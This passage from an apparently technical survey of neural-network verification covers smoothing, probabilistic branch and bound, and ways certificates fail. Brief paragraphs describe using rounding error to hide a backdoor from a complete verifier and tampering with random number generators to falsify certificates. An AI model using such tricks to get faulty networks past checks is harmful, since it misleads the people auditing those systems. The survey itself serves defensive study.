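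The likely cause is the linear approximation, which is accurate only for small changes. At σ = 0.5, the noise added to a CIFAR-10 image has a length of about 28. The paper's error bound applies to a later step of the calculation and does not cover this approximation.

### Segmentation

A smoothed segmentation network takes a separate vote for each pixel, using the same noisy copies of the image for all of them. Each pixel's certificate can fail. Hashemi and colleagues argue that the union bound, which adds up these failure probabilities, explains why smoothing does not scale to segmentation.

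The union bound reduces the maximum certified radius only slightly. A CamVid image has 691,200 pixels, so an overall failure rate of 0.001 allows each pixel a rate of about 1.4 × 10⁻⁹. By the same logarithmic rule, certifying a given radius then takes only about 2.9 times as many unanimous samples. With 100,000 samples, the maximum radius falls from 3.81σ to 3.54σ.

Pixels with a divided vote are probably the bigger obstacle. Near the outline of an object, noise may well split the vote 55 to 45. With two classes, this gives a radius of only 0.13σ, and taking more samples cannot increase it. A smoothed segmentation network therefore has to abstain on some pixels or certify only a very small radius.

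*Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) avoids sampling with a Lipschitz version of DeepLabV3, a widely used segmentation network. A Lipschitz limit on the whole output also restricts how many pixels can change together. If the network is 1-Lipschitz, changing pixel i requires its scores to move by at least mᵢ/√2, where mᵢ is its margin. Since all the scores together can move by at most r, any set of pixels that change at once must satisfy

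∑ mᵢ²/2 ≤ r².

If every margin is 0.2, for example, a perturbation of length 1 can change at most 50 pixels, however large the image is.

### Text

An attacker changes text by replacing, inserting or deleting words, and there is no natural way to add Gaussian noise to a word. Adding noise to a model's word embeddings gives a certificate, but it covers an ℓ2 ball in embedding space. Swapping one word for a synonym may move the embeddings outside this ball, and most points inside it correspond to no text.

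Smoothing can use random deletion instead. Levine and Feizi introduced this idea for image pixels, and it carries over to words. Suppose a text has L words and the smoothed classifier takes a vote among copies that each show only k randomly chosen words in their original positions. If an attacker replaces w words, a copy is affected only if it shows at least one of them. The probability of this is

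Δ = 1 − C(L − w, k) / C(L, k),

where C(L, k) is the number of ways to choose k words out of L. No class's share of the vote can change by more than Δ, so the answer stays the same if p_A > 1/2 + Δ.

For a text of 100 words with 10 shown, replacing three words gives Δ = 0.27, so a class with more than 77% of the vote is safe against any three replacements. Certifying against six replacements requires 98% of the vote. With seven, Δ exceeds one half, and this rule cannot certify any prediction. Showing fewer words would allow more replacements but give the classifier less text to work with. The argument also doesn't cover insertions and deletions, which shift the positions of all later words.

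Deterministic verification has the same difficulty in describing the permitted changes. For the sentence benchmark in the 2026 competition, the designers generated variants of each sentence by altering characters and words and by asking a language model for paraphrases. They converted the variants to points in a 30-dimensional space and took the smallest box that contained them all. A proof for the box covers every variant they generated, but another paraphrase with the same meaning may lie outside the box.

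## Bounding the violation probability by branch and bound

Optimisation can be used to bound the violation probability p as well as to check the worst case. A verifier proves that some parts of the perturbation region contain no violations and that others contain only violations, then adds up the probabilities of each kind separately. This gives lower and upper bounds on p that hold with certainty, so they need no confidence level.

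### Counting violations is harder than finding one

*The #DNN-Verification Problem* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023) proves that counting a network's violations is #P-complete. #P is the class of problems that involve counting the solutions to an NP problem, and the #P-complete problems are the hardest in the class. The proof builds on the translation of 3-SAT formulas into networks that shows ordinary verification is NP-hard. Each solution of the formula corresponds to exactly one violation, so counting the violations also counts the solutions.

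This result assumes inputs with a limited number of digits, but measuring violations among continuous inputs is just as hard. Suppose a puzzle has N variables, and the network first maps each input to 0 or 1 with a steep ramp around one half. Under uniform noise, all 2ᴺ assignments are almost equally likely, so p is almost exactly the number of solutions divided by 2ᴺ.

Even approximating p to within a constant factor is hard, because the estimate would show whether p is zero and therefore whether the puzzle has a solution. Plain sampling, however, can easily estimate p to within a fixed absolute error, using the same number of draws for every network.

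Marzari and colleagues' exact algorithm uses a complete verifier to check whether a box of inputs contains a violation and whether it contains a safe input. If the box contains both, the algorithm halves it and repeats the checks on each half. On a two-input example with 101 values per input, it counted 8,951 violations among the 10,201 points (87.7%).

For larger networks, the method estimates a lower limit on the count. It splits the input region repeatedly, keeping one half at random each time, until the exact algorithm can handle what is left. After s splits, 2ˢ times the remaining count equals the true count on average. By Markov's inequality, this estimate is at least 2ᵇ times the true count with probability at most 2⁻ᵇ. Dividing the estimate by 2ᵇ and taking the lowest result of t runs therefore gives a lower limit that fails with probability at most 2⁻ᵇᵗ.

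### Labelling boxes by sampling

A developer who wants to repair a network also needs to know where its violations are. Marzari, Corsi and colleagues show in *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees* that listing all the safe regions is at least as hard as counting, so they approximate the list instead. Their tool, ε-ProVe, draws inputs from a box and labels the box safe if none of them is a violation, or unsafe if all are. Otherwise it halves the box and repeats the test on each half, down to a minimum size.

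ε-ProVe applies the clean-run test from the opening section to every box. With 3,500 draws, a box in which more than 0.5% of inputs are violations passes with probability at most 2.4 × 10⁻⁸. The paper guarantees, with 99.9% confidence, that violations make up at most 0.5% of each box labelled safe. Its formula counts only the boxes that ε-ProVe returns, but it should count every box tested, since any of them could pass by chance. With 3,500 draws per box, the stated confidence still holds for up to about 40,000 tests.

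On two networks with two inputs each, ε-ProVe found safe boxes covering 78.5% and 43.7% of the input space in less than half a second. Computing the exact figures, 79.1% and 44.5%, took more than three hours each. On a robot-navigation network with 22 inputs, ε-ProVe took 61 seconds to find safe boxes covering 64.7% of the space, while plain sampling with a million samples estimated the safe share at 67.6% in 0.6 seconds. Plain sampling is therefore the better choice for someone who needs only the probability.

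### Early hybrids

*PROVEN* obtains guaranteed limits from a single linear relaxation. CROWN's lower bound on the margin against a given rival class is a linear function A·x + c. Whenever this function is positive at a random input X, the margin is positive too, so

P( margin > 0 ) ≥ P( A·X + c > 0 ).

CROWN uses only the function's lowest value over the region, while PROVEN uses its whole distribution, with almost no extra computation. For Gaussian noise, A·X + c is itself normally distributed. For independent bounded noise, PROVEN uses concentration inequalities. Let t be the positive value of A·x + c at the original input, and suppose that each coordinate moves by at most ε in either direction, with mean zero. Hoeffding's inequality then gives

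P( margin ≤ 0 ) ≤ exp( −t² / (2ε²‖A‖₂²) ).

For the linear classifier with 3,072 equal weights, this is the exp(−384) from the opening section. If the user accepts a violation probability of 0.0001, the certified radius for such a classifier is about 13 times the worst-case radius. PROVEN reports far smaller gains at that probability, at most 79% on small networks and 33% on large ones, probably because the linear bound must hold throughout the region and so becomes looser as the region grows.

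Mangal and colleagues proposed using optimisation to narrow the search for violations and sampling to estimate how common they are. They consider pairs of random inputs that lie close together, and call a pair a violation if its outputs differ by more than k times the distance between its inputs. Their algorithm places two copies of the network side by side and works backwards from the outputs to a set of polyhedra that together contain every violation. It then uses importance sampling to estimate how much of the polyhedra consists of violations.

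If the polyhedra had a total probability of 10⁻⁴ and half of that came from violations, about 100 draws inside them would estimate the violation probability to within 10%, while plain sampling would need two million. However, Mangal and colleagues report no experiments, and their algorithm compares the estimate directly with the limit, so it provides no confidence level.

Fazlyab, Morari and Pappas used semidefinite programming in 2019. For a ReLU with sum s and output h, the conditions h ≥ 0, h ≥ s and h(h − s) = 0 describe the unit exactly, but the last is quadratic. A semidefinite program replaces the products of variables with new variables and requires the matrix of these products to have no negative eigenvalues, which makes the problem convex. The number of entries in the matrix grows with the square of the number of units. In the *BaB-prob* experiments, this method verified none of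 the 49 toy instances in which the property held, and ran out of memory or time on larger instances.

### Branch and bound on two inputs

The ε-ProVe paper contains a network small enough to show how branch and bound narrows the limits on p:

s₁ = 4x₁ − x₂,  s₂ = −2x₁ + 3x₂,  f = −h₁ + 7h₂

Here h₁ and h₂ are the ReLU outputs for s₁ and s₂, and f serves as the margin. Both inputs are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The violations are the points below the line x₂ = 9x₁/11, so p is exactly 9/22, or about 0.409.

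A single CROWN relaxation over the whole square gives f ≥ −17.2x₁ + 21.8x₂ − 0.8 and f ≤ −12.4x₁ + 13.6x₂ + 8.4. The lower bound is positive on 56.9% of the square, so p is at most 0.431. The upper bound is negative on 4.7% of the square, so p is at least 0.047.

*Splitting the inputs.* The verifier computes lower and upper bounds on f for each box. A positive lower bound proves that the box is safe, and a negative upper bound proves that every point in it is a violation. The verifier adds the box's probability to the matching total and splits the boxes it could not decide. Plain interval bounds are enough here:

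| Width of boxes | Proved safe | Proved to be violations | Undecided | Limits on p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 to 1 |
| 1/2 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.75 | 0 to 0.75 |
| 1/4 | 0.375 | 0.188 | 0.438 | 0.188 to 0.625 |
| 1/8 | 0.484 | 0.297 | 0.219 | 0.297 to 0.516 |

The undecided boxes in every row are exactly those that the line x₂ = 9x₁/11 crosses, so deciding more of the area requires smaller boxes, and tighter bounds on f would not help. Each time the box width halves, the undecided area roughly halves and the number of undecided boxes doubles. With d inputs, each halving typically multiplies the number of undecided boxes by 2ᵈ⁻¹, which is 16 for five inputs and 256 for nine.

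*Splitting the ReLUs.* When the signs of s₁ and s₂ are fixed, f is linear:

- If s₁ ≥ 0 and s₂ < 0, then f = −4x₁ + x₂. This is negative throughout the case, which covers 1/3 of the square.
- If s₁ ≥ 0 and s₂ ≥ 0, then f = −18x₁ + 22x₂. This is negative on 5/66 of the square.
- If s₁ < 0 and s₂ ≥ 0, then f = 7s₂, which is never negative.

The fourth combination does not occur. The total is 1/3 + 5/66 = 9/22, so splitting two units gives the exact answer, which splitting the inputs only approaches. However, the pieces are no longer boxes. Their areas are easy to calculate in two dimensions, but with thousands of inputs, the probability of such a piece is hard to calculate.

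### Splitting the inputs: PV and probabilistic hulls

Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2025), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound*, split the input space into boxes. Their tool, PV, repeatedly takes the undecided boxes with the highest probability, bounds them with CROWN and splits those that remain undecided. It works with any distribution that has a formula for the probability of a box, including independent inputs, mixtures and Bayesian networks. For correlated Gaussian noise, the user adds a linear layer that correlates independent inputs, and PV splits the independent inputs.

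PV's bounds are valid whenever the user stops it, except that it does not yet account for rounding errors. They converge to p if ties have probability zero. In that case, PV can eventually decide any statement such as "p is at most 0.01", unless p is exactly 0.01. It can also combine several probabilities, for example to check that a hiring network accepts applicants from a disadvantaged group at no less than 80% of the rate for an advantaged group.

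Boetius and colleagues tested PV on three of the ACAS Xu aircraft networks, with five uniformly distributed inputs. The limits on p, in per cent, were as follows:

| Network | PV, 10 seconds | PV, 1 minute | PV, 1 hour | Exact value | Upper limit from ε-ProVe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,3 | 0.17 to 2.92 | 0.61 to 2.26 | 1.12 to 1.75 | 1.43 | 3.61 |
| 4,9 | 0.00 to 3.31 | 0.00 to 1.55 | 0.08 to 0.29 | 0.15 | 0.73 |
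| 5,8 | 0.90 to 4.13 | 1.55 to 3.10 | 1.97 to 2.57 | 2.20 | 4.52 |

An exact method took between 4.5 and 12.5 hours on more powerful hardware. ε-ProVe took 20 to 65 seconds, but its bounds hold only with 99.9% confidence. On the first and third networks, running PV 60 times as long made the interval about 2.6 times narrower. This 60-fold increase in time is close to the roughly 46-fold increase (2.6⁴) expected from the box count for five inputs.

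PV's running time depended more on the number of inputs than on the size of the network. On networks that predict income from census data, it took less than 30 minutes with up to seven inputs but more than an hour with eight. With four inputs, it took about as long on networks of up to 10,000 units as on small ones.

Cutting every box in half wastes effort if the boundary between safe inputs and violations runs close to one side. In *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) use random samples to choose better cuts. They keep mainly samples whose outputs lie near the boundary and fit a regression tree, a model that repeatedly divides the inputs at the most informative value. The resulting regions become the new boxes, or "hulls". CROWN still labels every box, so a poor sample can slow the method but cannot invalidate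 its bounds. The method assumes Gaussian inputs.

On nine ACAS Xu networks, the new method took 47 to 386 seconds and left 1.5% to 7.6% of the probability undecided. ProbStar, an earlier method for ReLU networks, took longer on every network and left 4.6% to 12% undecided. In theory, the new method can run until the total undecided probability is as small as the user likes. In these tests, Li and colleagues stopped it once no single undecided box had a probability above 10⁻⁵, but thousands of these boxes remained, so their total probability was still at least 1.5%.

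Basic branch and bound, which always halves the longest side, timed out after two hours on all nine networks. This baseline is weaker than PV, which chooses the input to split by estimating how much the bounds would improve. A run that times out can still give bounds on the violation probability. On versions of the networks with smooth units, the same baseline's lower and upper bounds were 1.6 to 23 percentage points apart when it stopped, after at most half an hour.

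The new method already had difficulty with nine inputs. On a rocket-landing controller with only 100 hidden units, it finished in 13 to 34 seconds but left between 8% and 65% undecided, having stopped splitting boxes with a probability below 0.001.

### Splitting the ReLUs: BaB-prob

Splitting the inputs is infeasible for images, because halving each of 3,072 inputs once would produce 2³⁰⁷² boxes. *BaB-prob* splits the ReLUs instead. Each piece is defined by conditions on the signs of the sums entering some of the ReLUs. Linear relaxation gives lower and upper bounds on the margin and on these sums. The bounds that make the conditions hardest to meet give a lower limit on the probability that an input belongs to the piece and is safe, and the opposite bounds give an upper limit. The method adds these limits over all pieces and splits the piece with the widest gap between its limits.

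This process must end for ReLU networks, for the same reason that ordinary branch and bound does. The simplest rule splits the units of the first layer first. Their sums are exact linear functions of the input, so the new pieces have exact boundaries. This rule worked best on fully connected image classifiers, but on convolutional networks, a rule that also estimates how much each split would tighten the bounds usually did better.

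The task was to decide within 120 seconds whether the margin stays positive with probability at least 0.95 under Gaussian noise. The last column shows the better of the two splitting rules:

| Networks | Inputs | PROVEN | PV | BaB-prob |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 10% | 92% | 48% |
| Sentence classifiers | 30 | 35% | 42% | 99.8% |
| MNIST, 6 layers of 256 ReLUs | 784 | 23% | 23% | 100% |
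| MNIST, 10 layers of 1,024 ReLUs | 784 | 7% | 7% | 57% |
| CIFAR-10, 4 convolutional layers, 32 channels | 3,072 | 3% | 0% | 33% |
| CIFAR-100, medium-sized networks | 3,072 | 49% | 7% | 57% |

PV does better with five inputs, and BaB-prob does better with 30 or more. On the CIFAR-100 networks, most of BaB-prob's successes needed little splitting, since PROVEN decided 49% of the instances with a single relaxation in a fraction of a second.

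#### Sampling returns

These results are not strictly guaranteed bounds, because the experiments estimated the probability of each piece from 100,000 random draws. Calculating it exactly is slow in high dimensions when a piece has many conditions. The draws pass through the linear bounds and not through the network, but they still introduce sampling error. The paper reports a confidence above 99.99% for more than 99.5% of the decided instances. The true confidence may be lower, because the paper's calculation treats the final set of pieces as fixed in advance, although the algorithm checks the total after every split and stops when it succeeds.

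Random sampling without a violation would give the same kind of certificate with much less work, since 180 such draws are enough to show at 99.99% confidence that p is below 0.05. Many of the tests would probably have produced such a run because the noise was very weak. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, it typically changed each CIFAR-10 value by about 0.04 of a brightness step. With exact probabilities, BaB-prob would prove something that sampling cannot, but the image experiments do not show that this is feasible.

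The three branch-and-bound methods compare as follows:

| | PV | Li and colleagues | BaB-prob |
|---|---|---|---|
| Splits | inputs | inputs, at cuts chosen from samples | ReLUs |
| Noise | any with a formula for box probabilities | Gaussian | any in principle; Gaussian in tests |
| Guarantee | certain | certain | certain in theory, statistical in tests |
| Complete | yes, apart from ties and exact equality | limits converge to p | yes, for ReLU networks and exact probabilities |
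| Inputs in main tests | 1 to 8 | 5 and 9 | 2 to 3,072 |

### The price of certainty

On ACAS Xu network 4,3, PV had bounded p between 1.12% and 1.75% after an hour. In the ε-ProVe experiments, a million random draws on another ACAS Xu network took 0.6 seconds. If p is 1.43%, a million draws give a binomial interval of about 1.39% to 1.47% at 99.9% confidence. About 55,000 draws would give an interval as narrow as PV's, even with only a one-in-a-billion chance of error allowed. The experiments used different computers, but that cannot explain the difference between an hour and less than a second.

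A tester needs four times as many draws to halve the width of a binomial interval, whatever the number of inputs. Input splitting with d inputs needs roughly 2ᵈ⁻¹ times as many boxes for the same reduction. As the user asks for more precision, the number of boxes therefore grows more slowly than the number of draws with two inputs, at about the same rate with three, and faster with more.

A guaranteed bound is worth the extra computation mainly for small networks with few inputs, when even a tiny chance of a false certificate is unacceptable. Another auditor can recheck the boxes, whereas a sampling result requires trusting that the draws were random and independent. The bound can also cover very rare violations. If a verifier proves that all but a billionth of the probability is safe, p is at most 10⁻⁹. Sampling would need 4.6 billion draws without a violation to show this at 99% confidence.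 Multilevel splitting can estimate probabilities this small, but without the same certainty.

Whether a box is safe depends on the network and not on the noise. If engineers learn that a sensor's noise differs from what they assumed, they can therefore reuse the boxes and recalculate the bounds from the new box probabilities without running the network again. They may have to split some undecided boxes further if the new noise makes those boxes more likely.

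## How each kind of certificate can be wrong

Even if its mathematics is correct, a certificate can be false when its assumptions fail. A deterministic certificate is a theorem about a network that computes with exact real numbers, but computers round after almost every step. A statistical certificate relies on the samples being independent and following the stated distribution.

### Rounding errors in verified networks

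Most networks use single-precision numbers, which carry about seven significant digits. Consecutive single-precision numbers near 100 million are 8 apart, so adding 1 to 100 million gives 100 million again. Subtracting 100 million then gives 0, but subtracting it before adding the 1 gives 1. The result therefore depends on the order of operations, which differs between libraries and chips.

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, used errors of this kind to find violations in regions that a verifier had declared safe. They trained small convolutional networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and checked them with MIPVerify, a complete verifier based on mixed-integer programming. Their attack has three steps:

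1. Darken an image until MIPVerify only just certifies it.
2. Use MIPVerify to find the input in the perturbation region with the lowest margin, which is now almost zero.
3. Make random changes of up to 2 × 10⁻⁷ to small patches of this input, keeping those that lower the computed margin, until rounding makes it negative.

They tried the attack on 32 images from each dataset with five ways of computing convolutions, and it succeeded in 82 of the 320 cases. Winograd convolution, a faster method with larger rounding errors, accounted for 32 of the 82. The attack first moves each image to the edge of what MIPVerify certifies, so ordinary photographs would rarely fail like this, but an attacker who can choose the images can also move them to that edge.

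CROWN certified 29 of the 32 original MNIST images and none of the darkened ones. Its bounds are loose enough that it stops certifying images while their margins are still much too large for rounding to matter, which gives some protection but no guarantee. Jia and Rinard also built a network in which one unit's sum has a maximum of exactly zero over the region, so in exact arithmetic the unit always outputs zero. The competing class has a constant score of 10⁻⁷. CROWN certified the network, but rounding lifted the unit's output above 10⁻⁷ for some inputs and changed the predicted class. Multiplying the final scores by 10⁷ would bring them to an ordinary size.

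Zombori and colleagues showed in 2021 that rounding can also prevent a complete verifier from detecting a backdoor, a deliberate fault triggered by a secret pattern in the input. Making tiny random changes to the weights defeated their construction, but they expected that others were possible. The risk is greatest for a buyer who relies on a verifier to vet a network from an untrusted supplier.

### Why careful rounding is not enough

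Jia and Rinard argue that verifying a slightly larger radius than necessary is not a sound remedy for rounding error, because a network can magnify the error by any factor. Computing with exact fractions would remove the error from the verifier, but it is slow, and the deployed network would have to use exact fractions too.

Directed rounding is more practical. The verifier rounds every lower bound down and every upper bound up, so the exact value always lies between them. PyRAT's developers say it is sound in this sense when it runs on a CPU.

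Szász and colleagues pointed out in 2025 that directed rounding still doesn't cover the deployed network. It gives an interval containing the output that exact arithmetic would produce, but the deployed network may compute something else. In the example with 100 million, the exact answer is 1, so a verifier could correctly report an interval that contains only 1 while the deployed network outputs 0. Szász and colleagues built networks whose behaviour depends on the order and precision of the machine's operations, and these networks misled every verifier they tested. A proof that covers deployment has to model the actual machine, including the order of additions, which varies from run to run on some hardware.

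Quantised networks avoid the problem by restricting weights and internal values to multiples of fixed step sizes. Every exact result is then a multiple of the product of the two step sizes. If this combined step is more than twice the largest possible rounding error, rounding a computed result to the nearest multiple recovers the exact value. But Jia and Rinard note that researchers have studied robust training and verification much less for these networks. No tool proved anything about the traffic-sign classifiers in the 2026 competition, which are an extreme example of quantisation.

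### Incorrect answers in the 2026 competition

Ordinary programming mistakes can also produce wrong answers. Ladner and colleagues list these totals for the main track of VNN-COMP 2026:

| Tool | Incorrect results | Where they occurred |
|---|---|---|
| Agate | 955 | 661 on sentence classifiers, the rest on 16 other benchmarks |
| NeuralSAT | 94 | 86 on sentence classifiers, 8 on SoundnessBench |
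| nnenum | 58 | 54 on sentence classifiers, 4 elsewhere |
| SuperSimple | 14 | networks built from logic puzzles |
| ACT | 10 | 7 on distribution shifts, 3 on ACAS Xu |
| SobolBox | 2 | image generators |
| CORA | 1 | networks built from logic puzzles |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | SoundnessBench |

The other five tools, including vibecheck and PyRAT, had none. The totals combine false proofs with missing or invalid counterexamples, which are much less dangerous because anyone can check them. Agate's developer reports that a last-minute bug corrupted its counterexamples, and the organisers accepted none of them.

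The organisers also changed how they check counterexamples. In earlier years, an input could lie slightly outside the permitted region, so one tool could prove a property while another "refuted" it with such an input, and both could count as correct. In 2026 the input had to lie exactly within the region. If the network's output missed the violation condition by no more than 10⁻⁴, the tool still got full points, but its counterexample could not overturn another tool's proof. The organisers acknowledge that their reference run also rounds, so borderline cases remain partly arbitrary.

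Nobody checks the proofs this way. The organisers can identify a false proof only if they know the answer in advance or a tool produces a valid counterexample. Otherwise, it earns full points.

The developers of α,β-CROWN designed SoundnessBench to expose such errors. Some of its 60 instances contain planted violations that projected gradient descent has trouble finding. The competition confirmed violations in 45 instances. α,β-CROWN found all 45, vibecheck found 39 and PyRAT found 7. SuperSimple, which searches only by projected gradient descent, found none, so a failed attack was not evidence of robustness on this benchmark.

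NeuralSAT's eight errors were all among the 45 instances with confirmed violations, but the published results don't show whether they were false proofs or faulty counterexamples. No other tool certified any of the 45. α,β-CROWN's one error was on the only instance without a settled answer, so it was probably a counterexample that the organisers rejected rather than a false proof.

Sarthak Das's tool *SobolBox* reports "no violation" without a proof. It runs the network on evenly spread inputs, uses numerical optimisation to search for the highest and lowest outputs, and treats the results as the full output range. The true range may be wider, so the tool can miss a violation. Das calls these answers "high-confidence but unsound".

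The organisers credited 204 of these answers as proofs. All but one came from benchmarks with five or fewer varying inputs, where a search can cover the region well. On the image generators, SobolBox got credit for nine proofs, one more than any other tool. It also made two errors there, both on instances with known violations, and the penalties reduced its score on that benchmark to zero.

### Proofs that another program can check

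A verifier can also output its proof so that a separate, much simpler program can check it. Checking a proof is much easier than finding one. In the small network from the section on α,β-CROWN, the verifier had to search for the multiplier β = 1.5, but anyone given this number can confirm the resulting bound by hand. A complete proof lists the splits and the multipliers for each case. The checker confirms that the cases cover the whole region and recomputes each bound, using exact fractions if necessary.

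By Farkas's lemma, a standard result on linear inequalities, if a set of linear inequalities has no solution, there are multipliers for which their weighted sum is a contradiction, such as 0 ≥ 1. Isac, Barrett, Zhang and Katz used this result in 2022 to add proof production to the verifier Marabou. On the aircraft collision-avoidance networks, proof production succeeded in almost all cases and added little to the running time.

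Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer, of the NeuralSAT team, have since worked on generating and checking such proofs. The competition doesn't require them, though Ladner and colleagues describe requiring them as a longer-term goal. One difficulty is that a proof grows with the number of cases, which can be enormous. A checked proof would still describe the network in exact arithmetic, so it would catch bugs in the verifier but not the deployment errors that Szász and colleagues exploited.

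### Rounding and random numbers in smoothing

Randomised smoothing also relies on exact arithmetic. In 2022, Jin and colleagues searched for inputs whose computed distance is within the certified radius but which get a different label. They found such inputs for more than half of a set of random linear classifiers, whose certified radius is the exact distance to the decision boundary. They also reported success rates of up to 2% for smoothed CIFAR-10 classifiers, though sampling errors may explain some of these successes.

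Voráček and Hein found a more basic flaw. Cohen's theorem relies on the overlap between the noisy copies of nearby images, but when a computer adds noise to a pixel value and rounds the sum, the possible results depend on the original value. A base network could use the last few digits of its input to identify the original image and change its answer abruptly. In their simplest example, smoothing certifies a radius of 1.26 despite a violation at a distance of 0.8.

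A network is unlikely to learn this trick by accident. Voráček and Hein correct the problem by drawing the noise from a fixed grid, so that the sums are exact. On the ordinary classifiers they tested, their certificates matched the usual ones, and the method ran at almost the same speed.

The random numbers can also be faulty. Suppose that 100 parallel processes each draw 1,000 noise vectors but start from the same seed. The program counts 100,000 samples, but only 1,000 of them are distinct. If all the answers agree, it reports a radius of 3.81σ at δ = 0.001, although the 1,000 distinct samples support only 2.46σ.

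Dahiya, Shumailov and Anderson showed that an attacker can deliberately make a certificate wrong by tampering with the random number generator. Their attacks changed the certified robustness by a factor of up to 81, and the standard statistical tests of randomness did not detect the tampering.

### Many certificates and repeated tests

False certificates add up over many images. At a failure rate of 0.001, 10,000 images can produce up to ten false certificates on average. With the usual 500 test images, the chance of at least one can be as high as 39% if the errors are independent.

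These figures are upper limits. In smoothing, for example, a sample may overstate the vote share without any violation lying inside the certified radius.

Using the same noise vectors for every image doesn't change the average number of errors, but it may make the errors occur together. Tuning the network on those vectors is worse, because they are no longer independent of the network, so the stated confidence no longer applies.

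Repeating a test until it passes also invalidates the confidence level. Suppose a network passes if 4,603 draws produce no violations. A network whose violation probability is 0.001 has a 1% chance of passing. If a developer reruns the test up to 100 times with new seeds and reports only a pass, the chance of getting one rises to 63%.

A milder version of this mistake appears in work that compares networks. In *Robustness Margin*, Kielhöfer, Bosman and colleagues propose measuring a network by the radius at which it is robust around, say, 95% of the inputs it classifies correctly. They use a verifier to find the largest robust radius for each of n images, then calculate a confidence interval from the sorted radii. To compare two networks, they recommend adding images until the intervals no longer overlap.

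An ordinary confidence interval is valid for a sample size fixed in advance. A test's false alarm rate rises from 5% to about 14% if the user checks the data at five evenly spaced points and stops at the first positive result, and to about 19% with ten points. Requiring that two 95% intervals don't overlap is stricter. Its false alarm rate is roughly 0.6% per check, so the total stays low over a few checks. But the experiments measured the error separately at each sample size, so they don't show how often the recommended procedure picks the wrong network. Confidence sequences, which Voracek used for smoothing, would allow the user to stop at any time.

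The formula for the paper's distribution-free interval also sets the lower end one rank too high. With 20 images, the lower end is the smallest radius observed. This is above the true value whenever all 20 radii are, which has a probability of 0.95²⁰, or 36%, instead of the intended 2.5%. The smallest radius is a valid lower limit only with 72 or more images. This may help explain why Kielhöfer and colleagues found that the method often rated one of two equally robust networks as more robust with fewer than 20 images.

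### When nobody knows the distribution

A violation probability depends on the noise distribution, which testers often choose for convenience. *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* replaces the single distribution with a set 𝒟 of plausible ones and asks for the worst result:

lowest value of P( m(X) > 0 ) over all distributions D in 𝒟, with X drawn from D.

The answer lies between the answers to the two questions from the opening section. It is never higher than the result for any one distribution in the set. If the set contains every distribution on the perturbation region, including those that always produce the same input, the worst distribution puts all its probability on a violation, if one exists, and the question becomes the worst-case one. The tester therefore still has to make an assumption, but about a set of distributions instead of a single one.

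To search the set, the method trains a small network to output a mixture of several Gaussian distributions, chosen to make the classifier fail as often as possible. It draws coarse patterns from the mixture, enlarges them smoothly to the size of the image and limits them to the permitted radius. The table gives the share of draws that left the answer correct, for a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 images that it classified correctly. The last column gives the share of images that withstood an attack:

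| ℓ∞ radius | Uniform noise | Learned noise | Gradient-based attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 99.7% | 96.8% | 34.9% |
| 8/255 | 99.3% | 91.0% | 6.3% |
| 16/255 | 97.3% | 76.3% | 0.05% |

The learned noise caused 9 to 13 times as many errors as uniform noise, so a tester who assumed uniform noise could be badly wrong about smoother disturbances of the same size.

However, the learned figure is not a guaranteed lower limit, because the search may miss the worst distribution in the set, and any other distribution gives a figure that is too high. The paper acknowledges that restricting the search to a limited number of Gaussians can leave a gap.

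Its own results show that the search can miss the worst case by a wide margin. Image-independent noise is a special case of image-dependent noise, so allowing the noise to depend on the image cannot improve the worst result. Yet at 16/255, the search gave 84.2% for image-dependent noise and 73.3% for image-independent noise, so the first figure is at least 10.9 percentage points too high. The method is useful for finding harmful distributions, but its result is not a certificate.

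### Stable answers can still be wrong

A certificate of stability concerns only whether small changes to the input can alter the network's answer, not whether that answer is right. Certified accuracy accounts for this by counting only correctly classified test images, but a deployed system has no true labels to check against and can return a wrong answer with a valid certificate.

Measures that leave out misclassified images can be misleading for the same reason. A classifier that labels every image "7" is perfectly robust around every 7 in the test set, so it would score higher than any real digit classifier on the measure of Kielhöfer and colleagues, despite being right about a tenth of the time. The 76.3% in *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* also excludes misclassified images. The network classified 87.7% of clean images correctly, so it was right on about 67% of draws across all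 images.

The perturbation region may also be unrealistic. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an ℓ∞ ball of radius 0.5 around any image contains the same uniformly grey picture, so no classifier can be robust at that radius around both a 3 and an 8. Smaller regions can leave out realistic changes. The MetaRoom benchmark in the 2026 competition concerns a robot's camera that moves or turns slightly, and α,β-CROWN proved 93 of its 100 properties. But these movements are on the scale of a hundredth of a millimetre or 0.00025 degrees. The benchmark lets every pixel vary independently over the range it takes during each movement, so the region includes many images that no camera position would produce. It still leaves out what the robot would see if the camera moved by a centimetre.
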